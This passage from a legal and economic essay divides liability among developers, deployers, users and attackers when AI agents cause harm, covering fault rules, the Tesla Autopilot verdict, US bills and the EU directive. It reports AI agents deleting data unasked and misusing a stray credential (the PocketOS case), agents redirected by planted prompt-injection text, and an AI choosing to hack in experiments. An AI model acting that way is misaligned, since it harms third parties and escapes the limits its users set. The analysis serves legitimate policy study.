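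If the 20 percent belonged to the storage service instead, the bookkeepers might still recover their full loss, because another defendant might have to cover that share. The user of an AI agent can be a victim or a defendant. If a manager's agent wipes the manager's own files, the manager's carelessness reduces what the manager can recover. In the running case, the manager is a possible co-defendant, so the manager's carelessness does not reduce the bookkeepers' claim.

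### Collecting the $100,000

The manager owed nothing in version 2, so to give every party a share, suppose that the manager had dismissed a warning that the agent could delete other people's files, and that the developer's model was worse at resisting planted orders than a reasonable alternative. The bookkeepers were not careless, and nobody can find the attacker. A jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the attacker, 25 percent to the developer, 15 percent to the deployer and 10 percent to the manager.

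| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Manager pays | Bookkeepers recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several liability | $25,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Reallocation | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

Under several liability, each party pays only its own percentage, so the bookkeepers bear the attacker's half.

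Under joint and several liability, they can collect the whole loss from any one of the three, but only once. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) describes this as the traditional rule in Pennsylvania. Whoever pays can seek reimbursement, called contribution, from the others. If the deployer pays $100,000 and recovers $25,000 from the developer and $10,000 from the manager, it has still paid $65,000 despite having only a 15 percent share, unless the court also divides the attacker's half among the three.

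Reallocation does that spreading from the start. It divides the missing party's share among the rest in proportion to their own shares:

payment = loss × own share ÷ (1 − missing share)

For the developer, that is $100,000 × 0.25 ÷ 0.50, or $50,000. If the victim was careless, the victim usually bears part of the reallocated share too. Suppose the bookkeepers are 20 percent at fault and everyone else's share shrinks by a fifth, leaving the attacker with 40 percent. The remaining shares total 60 percent, so the bookkeepers bear 20/60 of the loss and recover about $66,700, compared with $80,000 under joint and several liability and $40,000 under several liability.

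States were so divided on these rules that the Restatement offers five alternative versions. Some states make a defendant jointly liable only if its share of fault reaches a threshold. In New Jersey the threshold is 60 percent, which none of the three would reach. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses, such as the cost of restoring data, but not for pain and suffering. The bookkeepers could therefore collect everything from the deployer in California, but only $15,000 from it in a state with several liability.

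### The attacker's share

Under several liability, the worse a criminal attacker's conduct looks, the less the careless parties pay. The developer, deployer and manager would have owed only $10,000 between them if the jury had assigned 90 percent of the fault to the attacker, even though the risk of attackers was a main reason for the precautions the developer and deployer omitted.

Section 14 of the Restatement removes this effect. A person who is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional tort is also liable for the intentional wrongdoer's share. Even in a state with several liability, the developer could then owe up to $75,000 and the deployer up to $65,000, though the bookkeepers could collect no more than $100,000 in total.

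The words "specific risk" will cause disputes. They fit the developer well, since its fault was failing to train the model to resist planted orders. The deployer could argue that confining an agent to the tenant folders is a general precaution, which guards against hasty managers and erratic models as much as against criminals. That argument is weak for a program that reads documents from strangers, because planted orders are among the main dangers it faces. The manager has a better argument for owing only the $10,000, because the warning was about deleting other people's files and had nothing to do with attackers.

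Some states don't give an intentional wrongdoer a share in such a case. Florida's supreme court has held that a negligent business cannot reduce its liability by blaming the criminal it should have guarded against. If the jury leaves out the attacker and keeps the other shares in proportion, those shares become 50, 30 and 20 percent, the same as under reallocation.

States also disagree about whether fault can be assigned to unknown wrongdoers, which matters here because planted text seldom has a known author. Texas allows a defendant to name an unknown criminal as a responsible third party if it does so early and in enough detail. Louisiana has jurors assign fault even to people nobody can identify. Tennessee generally doesn't let a defendant blame someone whom the plaintiff could not identify and sue. With the shares in this example, the choice of rule could make a $50,000 difference to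 the bookkeepers.

### A driver and an automated system

One jury has divided a loss between a careless user and the maker of an automated system, though the system was a car's driver assistance, not a language model. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

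In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The judgment against Tesla came to over $42 million in compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Florida generally uses several liability, so the $42 million is Tesla's third of a total loss of about $129 million. McGee's two-thirds is about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay.

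Jurors don't explain their percentages, so nobody knows why they chose 33 and not 20 or 50, but the arguments they heard are public. The plaintiffs said the car should have had a system to prevent the use of Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The case also involved Tesla's marketing. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla showed that McGee's distraction was a but-for cause of the crash, but a design that let a distracted driver keep using Autopilot could also be one.

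Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars stop for phantom threats. These arguments concern whether the car was defective. If it wasn't, Tesla's share is zero and the loss is not divided.

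A minority share of the fault doesn't show that the conduct behind it was mild. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues from the percentages that a company should not face such a punishment when the jury blamed the driver most. But the jurors could award punitive damages only for gross negligence, which the instructions quoted by Hanson Bridgett (2025) define as a conscious disregard or indifference to other people's safety. Two people can both be grossly negligent even if one has a smaller share of the fault.

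Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, has asked the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek. That limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling had been reported by late 2026.

The facts resemble those of a manager clicking through a confirmation screen without reading it. The human supervisor stopped paying attention and hurt people who had never agreed to the arrangement. The jury put most of the responsibility on the supervisor but also held the designer liable for making inattention easy. This is only one verdict, and the appeal court may overturn it.

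### PocketOS

Fault is harder to divide in the PocketOS deletion of April 2026 because four companies were involved, including the victim. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS had created the token, which the agent found in an unrelated file, for managing web domains.

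Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side. The two accounts agree on the command and that Railway's API carried it out at once. Crane says every Railway token gave full access, but Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, while conceding that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

| Company | What a jury could hold against it | What it could answer |
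| --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS | It left a powerful token in a file the agent could read | It believed the token could only manage domains |
| Cursor | It advertised guardrails against destructive actions, which did not stop this one | The command went to an outside service with a valid token |
| Anthropic | Its model deleted data unasked, despite written rules against destructive commands | Comparable models might have done the same |
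| Railway | It deleted the volume immediately and without confirmation | The customer had supplied a token with full permission |

The evidence against Railway is strong because a safer design already existed. Railway's dashboard kept a deleted volume recoverable for 48 hours, and Abdelwahab had published code for delayed deletion in an earlier post. Railway has since added the same delay to its programming interface. PocketOS could not normally use that later change to prove carelessness, but it could use the delay that already existed in the dashboard.

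The agent's "confession" is weaker evidence than jurors might think. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it generated a list of the rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed. A model generates such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context, and the explanation need not match what produced the action. The log, together with re-runs on a comparable model, is better evidence.

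Suppose a jury assigned 35 percent of the fault to Railway, 25 percent to PocketOS, and 20 percent each to Cursor and Anthropic. These figures are invented, and contracts and the economic loss rule would probably stop most of the claims before they reached a jury. The amount recovered would depend heavily on who sued. If PocketOS sued over a $100,000 loss, it could recover at most $75,000. If a car-rental business that used PocketOS's software sued over the same amount, PocketOS would become a co-defendant, and the rental business might recover everything. If the jury had instead assigned 55 percent to PocketOS, PocketOS would recover nothing in a modified comparative fault state, but the rental business's claim would be unaffected.

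The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page lists Crane as the deployer, although Cursor built the program that ran the agent. Each company's share of the loss depends on what it did, not on who is labeled the deployer.

Part of the loss might be divisible. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data, and his customers spent that Saturday without their recent bookings. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored everything within 30 minutes once he and its chief executive were in touch. Railway had kept off-site copies, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. A jury could therefore separate the first hour or so, which nobody could have avoided once the volume was gone, from the long wait afterwards. The companies responsible for the deletion would have caused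 both losses, but Railway would deserve a larger share of the second if a careful host would have found the copies sooner.

### How people assign cause and blame

Percentages like these come from jurors' intuitions about who was to blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on such intuitions, with about 690 participants from Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which a user's request led an AI to hack hundreds of bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

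The table gives average ratings from the second and fourth experiments, with cause before the slash and blame after it.

| Story | User | AI | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user orders the hacking | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | Not in the story |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | Not in the story |
| The user orders the hacking, and the developer had ignored a warning from its tests | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
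| The user asks for money and leaves the AI unwatched, and the developer had skipped proper tests | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |

In the second experiment, which had about 50 people in each group, participants put more blame on whoever chose the hacking. When the user ordered it, participants blamed the user more than the AI, with an effect size of 0.96 (the average gap in blame divided by how much that gap varied between people). When the AI chose it, they blamed the AI more, with an effect size of 0.48. The ratings barely changed in a further version where the AI also chose the goal, seeking money to gain influence. Yao's framework makes the developer's strict liability depend on whether the agent adopted a new aim, but jurors may not see much difference between a new aim and a harmful method.

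Participants also didn't judge "cause" by the but-for test. When the user ordered the hacking, they thought the loss would have been about equally unlikely without the user or without the AI, but they rated the user as much more of a cause. Their ratings apparently reflected who had behaved badly. Section 8 allows jurors to consider this when they set shares, but the test for factual cause does not.

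Adding a careless developer hardly changed the AI's ratings, but it lowered the user's. In the story where the AI chose the means, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 38, even though in the new version the user had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, and the user's rating fell to 25 although the user's conduct had not changed. A user's lawyer might therefore help the client by describing the agent as several parts.

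Swapping the roles showed that people blame humans more than AIs for the same act. A human who did the hacking on an AI's orders received an average blame rating of 87, while an AI that did it on a human's orders received 47.

Unlike these participants, a real jury would have to give the AI's blame to somebody else. In the last row of the table, if we ignore the AI's rating and convert the remaining blame into shares, the developer has about 69 percent and the user 31. If the AI's blame goes to the developer, the developer's share rises to about 81 percent. The ratings were not designed for this arithmetic, since each was on its own scale and they did not have to add up to 100. Still, the gap is a reason for judges to tell jurors plainly that the model cannot have a share and that they should judge the developer by its own conduct.

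The experiments have other limits as predictions of verdicts. Participants read a few paragraphs of undisputed facts, while jurors hear days of disputed evidence. Participants also worked alone and got no legal instructions, whereas jurors are instructed and deliberate together. Every story was about bank hacking. None included a third party who planted an instruction, so the results are more useful for version 3 than for version 2.

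### A graph of culpability

Mukherjee and Chang would give courts a more structured method. Their earlier article argued that nobody can reliably separate human and machine contributions. In Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, they develop an option they had also raised there, which is to treat an AI's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. The AI would not become a legal person. A court would examine three features:

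- goal-directedness, as a stand-in for intent;
- predictive processing, as a stand-in for foresight;
- safety architecture, as a stand-in for the standard of care.

The court would then place these findings in a causal graph, which maps how the people, companies and AI systems affected one another, and use it to divide culpability among developers, fine-tuners (companies that train an existing model further), deployers and users. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. A graph would at least stop the parties from blaming the AI alone, because it links every AI back to the people who built, configured or instructed it.

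But the graph doesn't supply the weights needed to divide the loss. Suppose a court weighted each party in version 2 by multiplying two numbers. The first is how much the probability of deletion would have fallen if that party had behaved properly, which experts can estimate by re-running the agent. The second is a culpability score between 0 and 1. As before, the manager dismissed a warning, and a careful manager would not have started the run.

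| Party | Fall in probability | Culpability score | Product | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 50% |
| Developer | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 24% |
| Deployer | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 15% |
| Manager | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 10% |

The result is almost the same as the jury's earlier division. But the measured numbers are nearly the same for all four parties, so the culpability scores account for almost all the differences between the shares. If the court had scored the deployer at 0.6 instead of 0.3, the deployer's share would have risen from 15 to 27 percent, and no experiment on the agent could show which score was right.

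## Which liability rules follow from the attribution

The percentages of fault a jury assigns determine who pays for a past deletion. They also affect how careful developers and users are in future, and a division that looks fair can leave both with no reason to take care.

Suppose a developer can spend $30,000 a year on further training that makes its agent less likely to delete strangers' data, and the user, a large property company, can spend $11,000 a year on having staff check the agent's work. These figures are invented.

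| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss to strangers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| User only | 11 | 80 | 91 |
| Developer only | 30 | 55 | 85 |
| Both | 41 | 40 | 81 |

The total cost is lowest if both the user and the developer take care. But if courts charged each of them half of every loss, regardless of care, each would pay less by not taking care, whatever the other did. If the user takes care, the developer pays 50 with care (30 for the training and half of the 40 loss) and 40 without. If the user doesn't, the developer pays 57.5 with care and 50 without. The user pays 31 with care and 27.5 without if the developer is careful, and 51 with care and 50 without if it isn't. Neither therefore takes care, and the total cost is 100, the highest in the table.

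No other fixed split would get both the developer and the user to take care, because their shares of the loss would have to add up to at least 148 percent. When the user is careful, the developer's training prevents 40 of loss, so the developer must bear at least 75 percent of the loss for the training to save it 30. The user must bear at least 73 percent, because checking prevents 15 of loss when the developer is careful.

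Negligence avoids this because a careful party pays no damages. A court applying the Learned Hand test would require both precautions, since the developer's costs 30 and prevents 40 in harm, and the user's costs 11 and prevents 15. If the other party was careful, a careless developer would pay for the whole 80 and a careless user for the whole 55, so the developer prefers to spend 30 and the user 11. If both were careless and split the 100 equally, either could save money by becoming careful.

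The result depends on courts setting the right standard. If courts never expected users to check anything, users would stop checking, and the total would rise to 85. If courts expected users to read every document on top of their other checks, users would do it to avoid paying for the remaining loss of 40. The reading would cost another 25 and prevent only another 5 of loss, wasting 20.

It also depends on proof of factual cause. With a careful user and a careless developer, the expected loss is 80 when it could have been 40, so better training would have prevented half of the deletions. If nothing distinguishes those deletions from the rest, each has exactly a 50% chance of having been avoidable. That falls just short of the more-likely-than-not standard, so the developer wins every case. A careless user also wins every case, because user care would have prevented only 15 of 55 deletions.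 Re-running the actual run with a reference model can help identify the avoidable deletions, because the model may almost always stop before one deletion and almost never before another. Once courts can tell them apart, a careless developer pays for 40 and a careless user for 15, which is still enough to make both take care.

### The general model and its limits

The example is a case of a standard model in the economics of accidents. Steven Shavell used it in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), and William Landes and Richard Posner applied it across the whole field in *The Economic Structure of Tort Law* (1987). The aim is to minimise

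*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*L*

where *x* is what the developer spends on care, *y* is what the user spends, *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of harm given both, and *L* is the size of the loss. Each party should keep spending until its last dollar saves just one dollar of expected loss. A developer that bears a fixed share *s* of the loss stops too early, when its last dollar saves 1/*s* dollars. At a half share, it skips every precaution that saves less than twice its cost.

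Strict liability makes a party pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The table compares the rules, assuming that every victim sues and that courts judge cause and care correctly.

| Rule | Developer careful? | User careful? | Total cost | Who bears the remaining loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half each, regardless of care | No | No | 100 | Developer and user, 50 each |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | 81 | Victims, 40 |
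| Strict liability for the developer alone | Yes | No | 85 | Developer, 55 |
| Strict liability for the developer, which can recover from a careless user | Yes | Yes | 81 | Developer, 40 |

Negligence and the last rule in the table lead to the same precautions but differ in who pays for the accidents that still happen. This difference matters when the model's assumptions fail.

One assumption is that courts can observe how much care each party took. They can read the manager's order in the log, but a developer's choice of training data and rewards is much harder to see. If the bookkeepers can't tell whether the developer did the extra training, a developer facing only negligence claims can skip it and save the 30. Under strict liability it would still do the training, because skipping it would add 40 in damages.

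Negligence also has little effect on how often people carry on a risky activity. Suppose a year of clear-outs is worth 60 to the property company but costs 81 in total, including 40 in losses to strangers. The clear-outs aren't worth doing, but under negligence the careful developer and user pay only the other 41, so they carry on. Strict liability would add the 40 to the price of the service, and the company would go back to clearing out files by hand. This is Shavell's main argument for strict liability where the injurer's level of activity matters.

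It can also stop activity that is worth doing. If the clear-outs were worth another 30 to people who don't pay for them, such as future tenants, their full value would be 90, more than their cost of 81. The company would still stop, because it gains only 60.

Neither rule works well against a party that can't pay. If the developer's assets cover only half of each loss, training saves it 20 but costs 30, so it has no financial reason to train. AI companies can end up in this position. A newsletter by Kahn (2026), *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that Character.AI, whose maker was the defendant in *Garcia*, had filed for bankruptcy by October 2026.

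### Negligence or strict liability

One argument for negligence is that courts already apply it. Ryan Calo told Axios that plaintiffs would have to show a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while norms of reasonable AI safety are still forming. But he thinks negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing, much as it has in computer security. A negligence rule also lets a careful company offer a useful service without being liable for every harm the service causes.

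Product liability shifts the dispute from the developer's conduct to the model itself, so the bookkeepers could rely on re-runs with a reference model instead of finding out who approved which training run. This helps when they can't observe how much care the developer took. But if no better design was available, the bookkeepers still bear the loss, as they would under negligence.

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues for strict liability by comparing frontier AI with blasting and with keeping a tiger. The law calls such activities abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and can create large risks to others even when done carefully. Kyle Logue, a law professor at the University of Michigan, supports strict liability for physical harm. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to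 Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Weil's comparison fits some kinds of AI better than others. Under section 20 of the Restatement, an abnormally dangerous activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care, and must not be in common use. Training a model that can break into a power grid might qualify. Running an agent that tidies a landlord's files probably doesn't, because it poses little risk of physical harm and is becoming as common as driving, where American courts apply negligence.

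Kahn lists three practical objections from critics of strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source development, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last seems likely where a developer has to pay for mistakes in a customer's settings, because the developer's obvious response is to sell the finished service itself and control the settings.

The objection about open models is more serious. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the Senate hearing, notes that anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines and strip out its safety training. The developer can't monitor these uses, charge for them or withdraw the model, so strict liability would make it pay for risks it can no longer reduce. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models,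 arguing that they strengthen defences and transparency. Still, the developer decides whether to release the weights, and strict liability would affect that decision. If a release does more good than harm but earns nothing, the developer may be unable to pay for the harm.

According to Weil (2025) in *The Case for AI Liability*, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage small firms, and that the norms of AI are too new for tort law to rely on. The first point has some force, since a large company can absorb a $100,000 judgment and a start-up may not be able to. But the bookkeepers lose just as much from a deletion when the developer is small. The second point counts mainly against negligence, because a court can apply strict liability without knowing what a reasonable developer does.

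Very large harms are a problem for both rules. A catastrophe could cause more damage than a developer could pay for, so the threat of liability has limited effect. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil concedes that existing tort law falls short here, though he thinks liability suits AI well in general because the harms are likely to be traceable to particular systems and the people behind them. He has elsewhere proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal an uninsurable risk, so that a developer pays for the risk before a catastrophe bankrupts it.

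The rules can also be combined. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey favour a different rule for each type of harm, and ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on AI agents, called for more work on combining approaches. Sorting by type of harm fits existing law, which treats a broken leg, a deleted database and a bad bargain differently. A bad bargain can usually be left to the contract between the parties, but an injured stranger has no contract to rely on.

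The three versions also give some reason to sort cases by the source of the harm. Negligence works well in version 1, because the manager could easily have prevented the loss and a court can see the careless order in the log. If the developer alone were strictly liable, the manager would have no reason to check the drive next time. Negligence also works reasonably well in version 2, because the deployer's permissions are on record and experts can measure how well the model resists planted text.

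In version 3 the manager could have done almost nothing to prevent the harm. The developer's precautions are in training, which outsiders can't see, and the price it sets affects how many people run the agent. The case for holding the developer strictly liable is strongest here, because strict liability would influence both the training and the amount of use without making the user careless.

A special rule for version 3 would give developers a reason to dispute the classification. They would look for an ambiguous phrase in the request or a suggestive sentence in a file, and they could also point out that the stray credential was a necessary cause. Ramakrishnan's inference of carelessness is a more cautious alternative, though it would leave the bookkeepers with the loss if the developer could show reasonable care.

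### What the American proposals would change

Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported the Trump administration's preference for lawsuits over new rules by telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), it is unsettled whether the companies that design the systems or the people who deploy them should pay. The proposals before Congress and the states differ on this.

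The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise. However careful the developer had been, it would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, including when somebody misused the product in a foreseeable way. For a claim of careless design, the plaintiff would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence.

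Under the bill, a "deployer" includes anyone who uses an AI system for their own business, so the manager is one. The software company is a deployer too, but it also designed and coded an application that uses machine learning. That appears to make it the application's developer, so it could be liable for designing an agent with access to the whole drive. The manager is only a deployer, and would be liable as a developer only for substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it. The manager's order in version 1 was reckless but probably not an intentional misuse, so the bookkeepers would have to sue the manager under state law. The bill would preempt such claims only if they conflict with it.

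Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could seek repayment later. If the developer were present and solvent, the court would dismiss a deployer that had not violated the bill. Harm would include financial injury, so the economic loss rule would not block the federal claim. However, the bill's definition of a claimant includes companies, while its clause on lawsuits gives the right to sue to individuals and attorneys general. Until Congress resolved that mismatch, a bookkeeping firm might not be able to sue. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier.

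The narrower AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to address hacking by agents. According to 葉, operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards. The standard for developers is therefore close to negligence, while the standard for operators requires knowledge. The Act would close much of the intent gap in version 3, where using a stray credential to get past a missing permission looks like unauthorised access. It would do little in version 1, where the agent followed an order using access it had been given.

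Lori Trahan's draft, which Targeted News Service identifies as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, is the simplest and goes furthest. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, a developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. In version 3, the developer would therefore pay even if every comparable model would have used the credential. Such a rule needs a clear limit for versions 1 and 2, where a person ordered or planted the harmful act. Otherwise, developers would have to pay for harm caused by managers' reckless orders.

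The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has written two model bills for state legislatures. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. If the model was defective, the developer, distributor and deployer would be jointly and severally liable to the extent that their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, and the model's autonomy would not be a defence. Courts would consider whether the model's safeguards were reasonably robust against prompt injection and whether people could realistically use its controls. A confirmation screen that users have no time to read would therefore not protect the developer.

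The same bill would require developers to keep test results and records of the model's behaviour for at least six years. If they couldn't produce them, the court could assume that the missing records were unfavourable, so keeping no log could hurt a developer's case. This seems to be one of the most useful provisions in the proposals, because courts could adopt it alongside either negligence or strict liability.

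The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers strictly liable, but only for disasters. The thresholds include 100 deaths, serious injury to 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage in a year. Reaching the property-damage threshold would take over 10,000 deletions like the bookkeepers'. Independent deployers and users would be exempt from the Act, though not from other law. A developer that released a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, the rule that critics worried about open models fear most.

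The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, by contrast recommends that Congress forbid states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares this potential shield to the statutory defences that protect gun manufacturers, and Proskauer (2026) thinks it would serve a purpose similar to section 230's.

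How much it would protect developers depends on what "penalize" covers. A fine is certainly a penalty, but ordinary damages may not be, since they compensate a victim. The same framework would also let states keep enforcing general laws against developers, which could include tort law. If Congress read the word broadly, the developer would escape liability in version 2, where an attacker's crime redirected its model, but remain liable in version 3, where no third party did anything unlawful. That would reverse the incentives legislators should want, since a developer can often measure and improve its model's resistance to planted text.

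| Rule | Version 1: reckless order | Version 2: planted line | Version 3: stray credential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing negligence law | Manager and deployer | Attacker and deployer; developer if a reasonable alternative would have resisted | Developer if a reasonable alternative would have stopped; whoever carelessly stored the credential; often the deployer |
| AI LEAD Act | Manager under state law; software company for a defective application | Software company and developer, for defects | Developer, for a defect; perhaps the software company |
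| AI Agent Accountability Act | Probably no change | Probably no change | Developer without reasonable safeguards against hacking |
| CLAIM draft | Perhaps the developer | Perhaps the developer | Developer, even if careful |
| Model bill on product liability | As now, unless the model was defective | Developer and deployer jointly, if the model was defective | Developer, and a deployer that contributed, if the model was defective |
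| Model bill on catastrophes | No change | No change | No change |
| White House proposal, read broadly | Manager and deployer | Attacker and deployer | No change |

Under most of these rules, the bookkeepers would still bear the loss in version 3 if everyone had been careful and the model had no defect. Only the CLAIM draft clearly moves that loss to the developer.

None of this changes what a court would do today. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill. Trahan released hers six days later as a draft for discussion. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Congress had enacted any of these proposals. Any bill it has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

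### The European directive

The European Union imposes strict liability for defective products and has extended it to software. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can bring an older program under the new rules.

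The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but needn't prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may limit that defence.

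The directive covers death, personal injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, and only natural persons can claim. The bookkeepers would therefore have to rely on national law about fault.

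Suppose instead that the agent deleted a private customer's family photographs from the same storage service, and restoring them cost €2,000. In version 2, the customer could sue the software company as manufacturer of the program and the developer as manufacturer of a defective component, the model. The two would be jointly and severally liable if the defect in the model caused the loss. The attacker's crime would not reduce their liability to the customer, although both could try to recover the money from the attacker. In version 1, the manager's reckless order would not reduce their liability either, but the customer would first have to prove a defect. The manager isn't a manufacturer, so a claim against the manager would fall under national law.

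A court could reduce or refuse the award if the customer was also at fault, for example by ignoring repeated warnings to keep a copy of the photographs. A manufacturer can't exclude its liability to the customer by contract.

The directive partly addresses the objections about open models and small firms. It doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for that product. A manufacturer can also agree not to seek repayment from a small firm that supplied it with a software component, and the victim can still recover the full amount.

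### Contracts and insurance

The party that pays the victim may not bear the loss in the end. When the loss in version 2 was divided earlier, the deployer paid the bookkeepers $100,000, then recovered $25,000 from the developer and $10,000 from the manager, so it bore $65,000. If its contract with the developer caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, say $6,000, the deployer bears $84,000 instead. The cap does not bind the bookkeepers, who never signed the contract, so they could have collected the full $100,000 from the developer.

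An indemnity can shift even more, because it requires one party to repay what the other owes to outsiders. If the deployer had promised to indemnify the developer against all claims, the deployer would have to pay any damages won from the developer. According to the findings in the Future of Life Institute's bills, frontier developers routinely use business contracts to pass liability to companies with little ability to test the model or make it safer. Both bills would void any promise by such a company to indemnify the developer for liability under them. The AI LEAD Act would also forbid developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers.

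There is a case for leaving some of these contracts alone. In the opening example, if the developer is strictly liable and careful, the user's checking saves the developer 15 and costs the user 11. The developer could therefore offer a discount of 13 to users who check, and both would gain. The developer may also be able to tell who checks more easily than a court could, since the agent's log records every confirmation. Such a contract gives the user a reason to take care, whereas a blanket indemnity that a small deployer accepts because every supplier demands one mostly removes the developer's reason to take care.

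Insurance spreads the loss and makes the victim more likely to be paid, but it can weaken the incentive to take care. If an insurer charged the same premium whether or not the developer trained its model to stop when it lacks permission, the developer would save 30 by skipping the training. An insurer that could check for the training would charge a developer expecting 40 of losses much less than one expecting 80. It might also require logs, narrow permissions and tests with planted instructions before selling a policy.

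Such pricing requires an estimate of the risk. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, identifies foreseeability and causation as the main difficulties, because AI systems are opaque and fail in unpredictable ways. Insurers also have a problem when many losses arrive together. An insurer can cover thousands of houses against fire because few burn in the same week. If thousands of deployers run the same model and an update makes it misuse credentials, they may all claim at once, much as the CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers in a day.

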